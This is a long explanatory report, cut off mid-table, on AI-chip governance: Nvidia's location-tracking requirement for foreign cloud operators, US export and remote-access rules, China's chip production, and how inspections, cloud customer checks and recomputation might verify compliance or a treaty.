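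The operator installs a small program called an agent on each server. Nvidia says the agent sends the company readings from the GPUs, the server and the network, including power use, temperature, errors and how busy the GPUs are. Nvidia's service keeps the data for 365 days by default. The agent can't change the server's settings, and anyone can inspect its source code.

The service also runs a daily attestation check on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Owners of older Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, can enrol them, but the service's attestation doesn't cover Hopper. A neocloud full of H100s would therefore have a much less convincing report to show BIS than one full of Blackwells.

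The evidence about location also varies in strength. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes how operators sort their machines into "compute zones" by place. A new machine stays unassigned until the operator chooses a zone, so the label shows only where the operator says the machine is. Timing signals to Nvidia's servers are stronger evidence. An Nvidia official told Reuters that they would locate a chip about as well as other internet services can. Voltgrid News reports that CSET puts the accuracy of this kind of check at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. The tool can therefore show, at most, that a genuine GPU is running in roughly the right place.

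Fleet Intelligence is much milder than the features that foreign buyers have most reason to fear. A Chinese article on the new requirement, 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), says the tool is neither a GPS tracker built into the GPU nor a way to shut it down remotely. Foreign neoclouds that accept it might still refuse an operating licence.

A neocloud might still object to the tool for business reasons, because the neocloud would be telling its main supplier, which runs its own cloud service, how busy its GPUs are. Voltgrid News adds that Nvidia has not said whether BIS will get the data outside audits, which GPU generations the requirement covers, or what happens to operators that refuse.

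### How have buyers reacted?

The more than 100,000 GPUs already enrolled are weak evidence that buyers in general don't mind the tool. Their owners presumably enrolled most of them while the tool was optional, so these were the buyers least likely to object. Lambda, the early user that praised the tool, is also American, so the US government is its own.

The number of enrolled GPUs is also small. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in its latest quarter. If buyers spent $60,000 per GPU, including the equipment around it, that would be about 1.8 million GPUs, and the enrolled GPUs would be less than 6% of that total.

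Rudometkin, the Nvidia partner who called the new US rules a hurdle, gave one of the first reactions from Southeast Asia. He told Martin that honest customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance", and he worried that the US was "vilifying an entire region". But he was objecting to the licensing rules, not Fleet Intelligence, and he said it was too early to tell whether business would slow.

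Any reaction in the first days of December 2026 is bound to be tentative. Nvidia had not set a start date, so few neoclouds had probably faced a choice between installing the tool and giving up their next order.

### Why don't the losses show up in Nvidia's revenue?

Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up 103% from a year earlier, and its profit was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). This growth makes it hard to believe that the 2025 backdoor accusations badly hurt Nvidia outside China. It isn't evidence that mandatory tracking is harmless, because the quarter ended five weeks before Nvidia announced the mandate, and Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion for the next quarter also came before the announcement.

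Even the next few quarters may reveal little. Demand for AI chips exceeds supply, so when one buyer leaves, another can take the chips. If customers want D chips, the vendor can supply S, and a share x of orders disappears because of the feature, the vendor sells fewer chips only if

D × (1 − x) < S

The table shows what would happen if a vendor could supply 100 chips and a feature drove away 20% of its orders.

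| Orders without the feature | Orders with the feature | Lost sales |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 112 | 0 |
| 120 | 96 | 4 |
| 100 | 80 | 20 |

A vendor whose customers dislike the feature loses no sales during a severe shortage, but the same level of dislike cuts its sales by a fifth once supply has caught up. Prices might fall before sales do, since a vendor with a shorter queue has less power to charge more. Some customers might also keep buying from Nvidia while they test another vendor's chips, then leave a few years later.

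Nvidia is preparing to sell much more. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026) reports that its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion. *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company expects revenue to grow by about 75% in its 2028 fiscal year. If demand then fell short, losing buyers put off by the features would hurt Nvidia when it had the most chips to sell.

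The current mandate puts only limited revenue at risk. Nvidia groups sales to AI clouds with sales to industrial and other business customers, which together brought in $47.5 billion in the October quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier. If half of that came from foreign neoclouds and a tenth of their orders disappeared, Nvidia would lose about $2.4 billion a quarter, or 2% of its revenue, assuming no one else bought the chips. A mandate for every foreign buyer, or a feature that could stop chips from working, would put far more at risk. In CTILS's *Experts* (2025), experts including Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee at China's industry ministry, predicted in August 2025 that proof of backdoors would be a "huge blow" to Nvidia's global business. That is plausible for a hidden off-switch, but much less so for a disclosed program whose code customers can read.

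### Could verified chips sell better?

Several supporters of location verification predict that it would instead increase sales. If officials refuse or delay exports because they fear diversion, a chip whose location can be verified should be easier to approve.

Export approval rates matter more to chipmakers now that BIS requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Suppose that without verification features, officials would approve 60% of orders, and that adding the features drives away 10% of buyers. The vendor gains sales only if the approval rate rises above 67%. At 80%, it sells 72 chips for every 60 it would have sold without the features. If the rate stays at 60%, it sells only 54.

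So far, the claim that approvals would rise rests more on hope than on evidence. Nvidia's announcement ties Fleet Intelligence to BIS audits, not to faster licences, and Rudometkin was willing to adopt it only if it helped with approval. The people making this argument also have a financial interest in it. Rudometkin's company earns money when customers get their GPUs. Nvidia supplies the tracking tool free, so it would profit from extra chip sales and not from the tracking.

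Effective tracking would also cost Nvidia some sales that no government wants it to make. At about $30,000 each, the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate would have been worth around $14 billion. Nvidia now takes in more than eight times that much in a single quarter, and during a shortage it could sell the same chips to other buyers.

Nvidia may have decided that it would lose fewer sales by tracking some foreign customers than by letting Congress restrict exports to all of them. It announced the tracking mandate the day before its chief executive was due to face Congress over reports that its most advanced chips had reached China. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that called the overhaul a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter export controls.

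## Would the features speed up rival chip industries?

When a buyer switches from Nvidia to Huawei, Nvidia loses a sale and Huawei gains money and experience. Skeptics therefore worry that governance features would lead foreign governments and buyers to invest more in their own chips than they otherwise would. The features would be responsible only for that increase, because China was trying to replace American chips before anyone proposed the features, and export bans already push it to do so.

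China's main state fund for the chip industry, often called the Big Fund, raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019, before the broad US chip controls of October 2022. A third round of 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion) followed in May 2024, a year before the Chip Security Act. The fund covers the whole chip industry, so only part of the money goes to AI chips. CNAS (2025) argues that Xi Jinping was backing efforts to replace Nvidia long before the US restricted the company's exports.

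The features would have to add a lot to Chinese chip output to matter much. If output were already doubling every year, features that raised it by 20% would let China reach any given level only about three months sooner. They would have to double output to speed China up by a year.

### How many AI chips can China make?

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI compares its Ascend chips with Nvidia's:

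| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips in 2026 (estimate) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, measured in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak operations per second, current leading chip | 2 quadrillion | 13.5 quadrillion |
| Transistors per square millimetre, best process in 2026 | 113 million | 224 million |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but those chips provide less than 4% as much computing power. Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies also make AI chips. If Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese production, as Epoch AI assumes, China's total output has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s, which is under 5% of Nvidia's.

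The tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and the rest depend on foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

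Manufacturing equipment is the other limit. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* suggests that without these controls, Chinese chipmakers might be at or near parity with the world leaders. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced machines before 2030. Under optimistic assumptions about memory production, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. Nvidia is projected to make the equivalent of nearly 100 million in 2028 and could be making far more by 2030.

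Market-share figures can make China look much closer to independence than it is, because the American and Chinese governments have largely shut Nvidia out of the Chinese market. Chinese companies could supply that whole market and still leave their customers very short of computing power. Park's *The Great Decoupling* reports a projection by the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market will fall from 39% in 2024 to 8% in 2026, with Huawei near 50%. According to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market*, Morgan Stanley expects domestic suppliers to meet 86% of Chinese demand by 2030.

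Huawei's AI chip sales are much smaller than Nvidia's. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Nvidia's data-centre business takes in about nine times that much in a single quarter.

Huawei can't meet current demand. It recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60%, citing tight component supplies, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If governance features sent more customers to Huawei now, the main effect would probably be higher prices and longer waits. The extra revenue could pay for new factories, but not for lithography machines that nobody is allowed to sell to China.

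### What happened when access to Nvidia changed?

When the US tightened its controls, Chinese laboratories mostly looked for other ways to use Nvidia chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said the problem was bans on advanced chips, not money. According to CSIS, he also said Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power for the same results, because they had to use Nvidia's H800 instead of its more powerful H100. Other laboratories turned to smugglers or rented chips abroad. Senator Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

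DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, it couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. In September 2026 leading Chinese laboratories still trained largely on Nvidia chips and used more domestic ones to run finished models. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia for this purpose. Restrictions have therefore given Huawei customers, but mainly for running models, which its chips can already do.

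When Washington loosened its export controls in 2026, Beijing still restricted what Chinese companies could buy. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) noted in June that US officials had approved sales of advanced chips to some Chinese companies, but Chinese authorities had not allowed the purchases. In July, Beijing told leading AI companies that they could buy some H200s if they said how many they wanted and why. The total might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Zafar's *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (2026) reported that the companies had asked for more than twice that.

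The first deliveries of the permitted chips arrived in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In November, CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026) reported that hundreds of thousands of H200s were unused in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them into the mainland.

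That number looks too high. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, before it stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At about $30,000 per chip, those sales would amount to about 80,000 chips, and the previous quarter's sales would add fewer than 30,000.

Chinese companies wanted more Nvidia chips than their government would let them have. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing was trying to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still pursuing self-sufficiency. That fits how Beijing rationed the H200, even though the chip had no off-switch or operating licence for it to object to.

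### Would foreign control drive buyers away?

Many Chinese companies prefer Nvidia's chips, so Beijing has to overrule them to help Huawei. A feature that let Washington track or stop those chips would give Beijing a good reason to do so, as its questioning of Nvidia over the H20 suggested. The companies could hardly argue that foreign control was harmless. If they switched to Huawei, their orders would help pay for Chinese factories, and their engineers would find and fix flaws in Huawei's software. Epoch AI thinks this feedback could eventually make the software competitive, but that it has barely begun.

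People have long made a similar argument about export bans. CNAS's *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China* (2023) warned that cutting China off would speed up its drive for chip independence, and Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* says restrictions have accelerated domestic investment. This is only indirect evidence about governance features, because a ban forces buyers to find another chip, while a location check lets them keep using the one they have.

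Supporters can argue that the features would slow rival chip industries. If a Chinese cloud company could legally buy a good American chip with a location check, it would need Huawei less, and its programmers would keep writing for Nvidia's software. CNAS saw narrower rules as a way to avoid the "de-Americanization" of chip supply chains.

Large enough US sales could crowd out Chinese chips for a while. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if the US exported three million H200s in 2026, China's own chipmakers could not match their computing power before 2028 or 2029. CFR presents this as a reason not to sell them. But Beijing was considering accepting fewer than 200,000, so it could prevent dependence on US chips even if Washington wanted to encourage it.

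In Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*, Janet Egan of CNAS argues that selling chips to China is unlikely to create lasting dependence. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* adds that China already wants to catch up and that American sales give it the means to do so. If they are right that Beijing's goal of replacing Nvidia barely depends on what Washington sells, the argument that governance features such as location checks would provoke China into building its own chips is weaker too.

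Both accounts also depend on which feature is used. A location check leaves a buyer's chips running, so the buyer can rely on them fairly comfortably. An operating licence shuts the chips off if a foreign government refuses to renew it, so a company has more to lose the more it depends on them. Selling chips on condition of a location check might therefore keep buyers loyal, but requiring an operating licence would give them a strong reason to look for a replacement.

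Location checks could also help Huawei by cutting off the smuggled chips it competes with. In The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, the analyst Sanders argues that the checks could reduce chip smuggling to negligible levels. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers brought the equivalent of about 330,000 H100s a year into China in 2024 and 2025. To replace that supply, Huawei would have to raise its 2026 output by about 38%, and it doesn't have enough memory chips to do so. Losing the smuggled chips would push Chinese buyers further towards domestic ones, but this would result from enforcing the existing ban, which is why supporters want location checks.

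### What evidence would settle it?

The cleanest test would be to offer buyers the same chip at the same price, with and without the feature, and see how many switched suppliers. Nobody has run that test in China, but Beijing should act differently depending on which of the two explanations for its behaviour is right. If it mainly fears foreign control, it should restrict the most controllable chips most tightly and loosen the restrictions when a vendor removes the controls. If it mainly wants to protect Chinese chipmakers, it should admit foreign chips, whatever their features, only for work that domestic chips can't yet do.

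The H200 fits the second pattern better. Beijing let some in when Chinese laboratories were short of training chips, but kept the numbers low. Security concerns may still have played a part, since The Straits Times mentions cybersecurity as well as protection of the domestic industry. The H20 is a less useful test, because talk of tracking coincided with insulting remarks from a US official.

Testing the dependence story requires knowing whether companies that received H200s ordered fewer Ascends as a result, and the public figures don't show that. ByteDance and Tencent bought both, according to Tom's Hardware and the earlier reports of H200 deliveries, which suggests that during a shortage Nvidia chips add to Chinese ones more than they replace them.

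Nvidia's new tracking requirement for foreign neoclouds could provide better evidence. Researchers could compare the share of orders that neoclouds move to other vendors with the share moved by foreign companies that don't have to enrol. But other rules changed at nearly the same time, which would complicate the comparison. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November Nvidia told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. The US then announced licences for five more countries. Excluding those countries would remove the effect of the licences but not of the revenue rule.

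The evidence so far suggests that location checks would speed up China's chip industry only slightly. Off-switches could speed it up much more, but no vendor has sold AI chips with them, so their effect can't be measured yet.

### Would allies and third countries build their own?

China would have built its own chips anyway, so governance features may do more to change plans in countries that were content to buy American chips. Some were already uneasy about depending on foreign technology. The European Union's Chips Act of 2023, for example, aims to double Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. The Act predates any US bill to track exported chips, so tracking can't have prompted it, but an off-switch under foreign control would strengthen the case for spending more.

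Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access without a governed alternative pushes demand to providers outside Western rules. The paper is mainly about downloadable AI models, but it also describes how uneven access to computing is. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer GPUs. The United States has about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. Gomes supports hardware governance, including FlexHEG, as long as a multilateral institution oversees it, which suggests that some countries may object less to the features than to American control of them.

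Most countries can't make advanced AI chips, so a dissatisfied buyer would have to find another foreign supplier. The Straits Times says Huawei is exploring markets including Malaysia and Egypt, as part of a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese technology. But in October, HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026) reported that the company was keeping its chips mainly for the home market and planned hardly any exports. A buyer in Malaysia who wants to avoid American tracking may therefore have to wait several years for a Chinese alternative.

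Allied governments could help China much more by relaxing their own controls than by buying Huawei's chips. Controls on Dutch lithography machines and South Korean memory, as well as on American technology, limit Chinese production. CNAS advised the US to coordinate governance features with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, and noted that the few countries that control the supply chain could together put the features in every leading chip. If Washington imposed the features alone, these allies might become less willing to enforce controls on equipment and memory.

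Chip-stacking tools show how useful such cooperation is. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits because it can't print them densely enough, and export controls don't cover much of the equipment it needs. Besi, a Dutch company that makes chip-bonding machines, got about 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter, according to Epoch AI. The increase shows how quickly Chinese companies buy foreign tools when they can, though it has nothing to do with chip tracking.

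### How long would the features stay useful?

A Chinese supply chain would be independent if it could make enough chips to train frontier models without foreign parts. CNAS (2023) warned that weakening American companies' dominance would erode a key means of governing AI, though not immediately.

A location check is valuable for export controls as long as smuggled Nvidia chips are much better than Chinese ones or much easier to get. An operating licence likewise gives its issuer power only over buyers who can't replace their chips. If Huawei could supply a good substitute within a few months, refusing to renew a licence would be expensive and inconvenient for the buyer but not a serious threat.

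A treaty would need Chinese cooperation much sooner. Huawei's 2026 output equals almost nine clusters of 100,000 H100s, the size O'Gara and colleagues gave in 2025 as an example for frontier training. Huawei's output is under 4% of Nvidia's, but it is already enough for a secret project, and an agreement that governed only American chips would not prevent one. China would have to put compatible features in its own chips or accept inspections of them.

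Chinese chips would take longer to matter for commercial use worldwide. Even if Huawei produced 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 and Nvidia's output stayed at its 2028 level, Huawei would account for only 11–15% of the two companies' combined output.

Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The first Ascend chip with stacked circuits is due that year, and Huawei's target of matching a much more advanced manufacturing process in 2031 depends on breakthroughs it hasn't yet made. China could become independent sooner in chips for running models, since its laboratories already use domestic chips for much of that work. Thompson (2026) reports in *China's AI superchip set to reshape the 'arms race'* that Huawei has brought its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward to early 2027.

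Location software is ready now, so it could be useful for several years before China has good substitutes for the chips it runs on. A new off-switch built into the silicon would not reach the great majority of the world's computing power until 2031 or later, about when Huawei hopes its stacked chips will be catching up. The off-switch is also the feature most likely to push buyers towards Chinese chips, and it could become widespread just as those chips become good substitutes.

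## Would inspections or cloud oversight work better?

Features built into chips are contentious because someone has to develop them, foreign buyers have to accept them, and smugglers can tamper with them. A government could avoid many of these problems by sending inspectors to data centres, or by making cloud companies check who their customers are and report large computing jobs. Neither approach needs a new chip, but they reveal different things, so which works best depends on the type of violation.

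In this comparison, ping-based location checks represent chip features, because they are much closer to general use than operation counters or operating licences.

| | Location checks by ping | Inspections | Duties on cloud companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they reveal | Roughly where an installed chip is | Which machines are at a site, and whether they are real | Who rents chips, how many and for how long |
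| Speed | Minutes to a day | Weeks or months between visits | Identity before the job starts, usage within days |
| Scale | Extra checks cost very little | More sites need more staff | All customers of a company that cooperates |
| Access needed | A network connection and a signed reply | Entry to the building, and usually the host government's consent | Customers' identities, owners and bills |
| What they miss | Chips in transit or offline, and remote users | Changes between visits, and usually remote users | Firms that use their own chips, false identities, and jobs split between providers |

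### Pings against inspections

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET compared the ways to locate an exported chip in their 2026 report on tracking. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, as Feldgoise told Tavenner, and reviewed five categories:

- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes GPS, pings, and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to

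Only physical inspections and pings passed. All the others were too insecure, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. Avellar and Grunewald say, for example, that an auditor-directed video tour takes fewer resources than a visit but is easier to fake, such as with an AI-generated feed.

The CSET researchers compared the two methods that passed, pings and inspections, in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. They modelled what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. The researchers still recommend that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria.

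The result is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on one particular choice of numbers. But all 10 million scenarios are simulated, and no government has run pings against real smugglers on a large scale, so the simulation has to assume how often smugglers would fool them. If smugglers could fool every ping, inspections that caught anything would outperform pings, so the scenarios evidently didn't include that case.

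Detections per dollar is also a narrow measure because it leaves out the quality of the evidence. An empty rack found by an inspector is much stronger evidence than an unanswered ping. Even at its best accuracy of about 20 miles, a ping can't show which of two data centres in the same city has the chip.

Pings are cheaper to repeat than inspections because a server can run another check at almost no cost, while each visit takes about as much work as the last. Suppose a pair of inspectors needs three working days per site, including travel, and so can make about 80 visits a year. The ten extra officials that the Congressional Budget Office expects the Chip Security Act to require could visit 400 sites once a year if they did nothing else. Monthly visits to the same sites would take 120 inspectors.

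Inspections are more practical at large data centres, where a single visit can cover 50,000 chips. They are a poor way to watch hundreds of small resellers, any of which might be a front for smugglers.

Each inspection might reveal more if the machines also monitored one another. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a check in which neighbouring systems regularly confirm that they are still together, so a smuggler would have to move the whole group. The check doesn't show where the group is, but an inspector who found one machine would have some evidence of where the rest were.

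### The US rule on remote access

Neither a ping nor a count of servers shows who is renting a chip over the internet. Until recently, US law mostly didn't restrict such rentals. BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein. A Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 could therefore rent thousands of them in Malaysia. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (February 2026) described remote access as "a path of least resistance" around limits on chip exports.

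A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 largely closes this path for big customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out how it works:

1. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them abroad, needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.
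2. Exporters and data centres must investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them indirectly.
3. If a data centre takes on such customers after it has received its chips, the owner or operator must get a licence at that point.
4. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

Officials will decide applications case by case. The same rule requires new licences for chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. It exempts US-headquartered companies from these licences only if someone files monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

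"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cutoff is roughly 760 H100s, less than 1% of a cluster of 100,000. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would take just over a year to reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The rule therefore covers customers far too small to train a frontier model quickly.

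Cloud oversight reaches users whom location checks can't because it depends on where the customer is headquartered. If a Chinese AI laboratory rents capacity above the limit from a data centre in Singapore, the data centre's operator needs a licence, even though the chips haven't moved. The United States can't easily police the data centre, but it can deny the operator more American chips.

Customers could try to stay under the limit by splitting their work across data centres. Data centres that share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole count as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Chinese company might rent 700 H100s in each of 20 unconnected data centres, for a total of 14,000. If it linked the data centres to train one model, they might count as one. But it could run finished models in all 20 without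 linking them.

The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. A company like ByteDance could rent thousands of chips for recommendations without a licence. If it then used some of them to train a language model, enforcing the rule would depend on the operator noticing the change.

Chips inside the United States are another gap. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* points out that Chinese firms operating in the US can buy the same advanced chips there. The remote-access rule applies to exports and to transfers abroad, so it seems not to cover these firms, and a location check would show that their chips are in a permitted location.

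### What can a cloud company know about its customers?

The rule relies on know-your-customer duties, similar to banks' identity checks. A cloud company would check a customer's identity, ultimate owners, key staff and stated purpose. Ansari considers this technically straightforward for a single provider.

Cloud companies also keep useful records for their own purposes, including the type of chip, the hours of use, the power drawn and how much data the machines exchange. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim under which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reached set fractions of a legal threshold. They wouldn't need to look at the customer's data or code.

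An H100 running at 40% of peak speed would need about 7 million hours to perform 10²⁵ operations. A customer with 10,000 chips would reach that threshold in 29 days, and a warning set at half of it would come after about two weeks. But if the customer divided the work equally among four providers, each would see only a quarter of the operations and none would issue a warning. Detecting the combined total would require providers to share records about their customers, possibly across borders.

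Bills also don't show what the customer is doing. Researchers have built software that recognises AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Even without disguises, most of its flags could be wrong. Suppose 100 of a provider's 10,000 jobs are AI training, and the software misclassifies 5% of those jobs and 5% of the rest. It would correctly flag 95 training jobs but also flag 495 others, so fewer than one flag in six would be right. The software also wouldn't settle the recommender problem, because training a recommender system is AI training too.

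The bigger weakness is that the company doing the checking earns money from the customer. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an operator can't escape the rule just by refusing to ask. But it is still hard to prove what an operator in another country was aware of. The incentives look even worse under the January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, because a Chinese cloud company would have to turn away Chinese customers on the US government's behalf. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the buyer in China must vet its own customers and keep prohibited users from gaining remote access.

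Rules for cloud providers don't cover what a company or an army does on its own chips. They are therefore a good way to control the use of rented chips, but they do little about smuggling or a rival state's military programme.

### Could states verify a treaty without new chips?

Two rivals wouldn't trust reports from each other's cloud companies. They could instead combine inspectors, power monitoring, network taps and recomputation. The strongest argument for this combination is speed. Inspectors could start now, and network taps would probably be ready before the first chips with new governance circuits.

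Power use helps inspectors decide where to look. Training the language model BLOOM drew about 150 kilowatts on average, whereas a cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw about 70 megawatts for the chips alone. That much power is hard to hide from an electricity company, and infrared images can reveal the heat from an undeclared site. But power use alone doesn't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for the method.

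Recomputation would test whether a declared data centre is doing the work its owner claims. The rival would pick random samples from network-tap recordings. The owner would load each sample, with the program and data that supposedly produced it, into a small group of computers that both sides trust. Those computers would repeat the calculation and compare the result with the recording.

The rival needs few samples to catch a large violation. If forbidden work made up 10% of the total, 29 random samples would have a 95% chance of including some of it. At 1% the rival would need 299 samples, and at 0.1% about 3,000. This assumes that the taps record all the work and that forbidden work always fails the comparison. The second assumption is hard to meet because GPUs that repeat a calculation can round numbers slightly differently, and a cheater might hide something in the differences that the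 checkers allow.

The two states would still need some hardware that both trust, but much less of it. To repeat one thousandth of the work of 100,000 chips, they would need the computing power of about 100 chips. They could buy these from several suppliers and guard them jointly, which is easier than building trusted circuits into every chip.

Occasional inspections would be too slow without such equipment. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the US and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. If inspectors had the same allowance for 50 large data centres and chose a site at random each time, a forbidden 100-day training run would have about a 10% chance of a visit. In the earlier cheating game, the chance of detection had to exceed one third, which would take more than 70 visits a year. Inspectors would also have to recognise what the chips were doing, and an operator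 can stop a program much faster than a country can move a missile.

Inspectors who live at the site would avoid the delay, and rivals have accepted such intrusive inspections before. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, American inspectors spent 13 years at a missile factory in Russia, mostly watching what came out of the gate, while Soviet and then Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. But the important traffic at a data centre runs through cables, so inspectors would need to install network taps to watch it. A military laboratory might well refuse the taps, or refuse to load its code into a shared computer, however well both sides guarded the computer.

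Political trouble can also end inspections. The pandemic halted New START inspections in 2020, and they had not resumed when Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. A chip that sends signed reports doesn't require inspectors to enter the country, but its owner can disconnect it just as suddenly.

All these methods work best at sites that a state has declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material but didn't detect its secret weapons programme, part of which was at the same complex. Neither recomputation nor governed chips in declared data centres would be any better at finding a hidden one.

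### Using the methods together

For export controls, the obvious way to combine pings and inspections is to ping every chip and follow up anomalies with video or on-site inspections, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest. Inspectors would also have to check data centres that aren't connected to the internet and some chips that passed the ping check.

Both methods depend on knowing where each chip is supposed to be. IAPS recommends a central chip registry alongside pings, and CNAS suggests that BIS require companies to report every export, re-export or change of ownership of a controlled chip. Without such records, a failed ping might mean only that a chip had been legally resold.

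The earlier order for 50,000 chips shows which violations each method can detect. If the cloud company sold 10,000 of them to a broker, pings would be the quickest way to notice, and an inspector could confirm that the racks were empty or full of replicas. If it rented the other 40,000 to a Chinese AI laboratory, neither the pings nor the inspector's count would show anything wrong. Only customer records or intelligence about the laboratory would reveal the violation.

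A dishonest company could falsify its customer records, but comparing them with data from the chips could expose this. Over 30 days, 40,000 chips running nonstop provide 28.8 million chip-hours. Suppose the company's bills account for 20 million, while Nvidia's monitoring software shows that the chips were busy for 27 million. The unbilled 7 million would be enough for a training run of 10²⁵ operations on H100s. The company might have used the time itself, but it would have to explain how. It could also tamper with the monitoring software, but a counter inside the chip that the owner couldn't alter would make tampering much harder.

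## Does hardware governance serve AI safety or geopolitical control?

Hardware governance can be used to keep AI development safe everywhere or to keep one country ahead, and people often confuse these purposes. Keeping development safe everywhere requires limits on every leading developer, including those in the country that designs the chips, whereas keeping one country ahead requires limits only on its rivals. A counter that a chip's owner can't alter would be as useful to a government that wants to hold back a foreign rival as to a safety regulator checking a developer's claims.

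The hardware governance features now in use, and those Congress is close to requiring, mainly serve geopolitical control. Nvidia's tracking requirement, for example, applies only to cloud companies outside the United States. Designs that would apply to everyone are still proposals and early prototypes.

### Whose chips, and whose rules?

The easiest way to tell what a proposal is for is to ask whose chips it covers and who could change the rules.

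| Proposal | Chips it would cover | Who could change the rules | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | American AI chips abroad | The US government | Keeping chips away from rivals |
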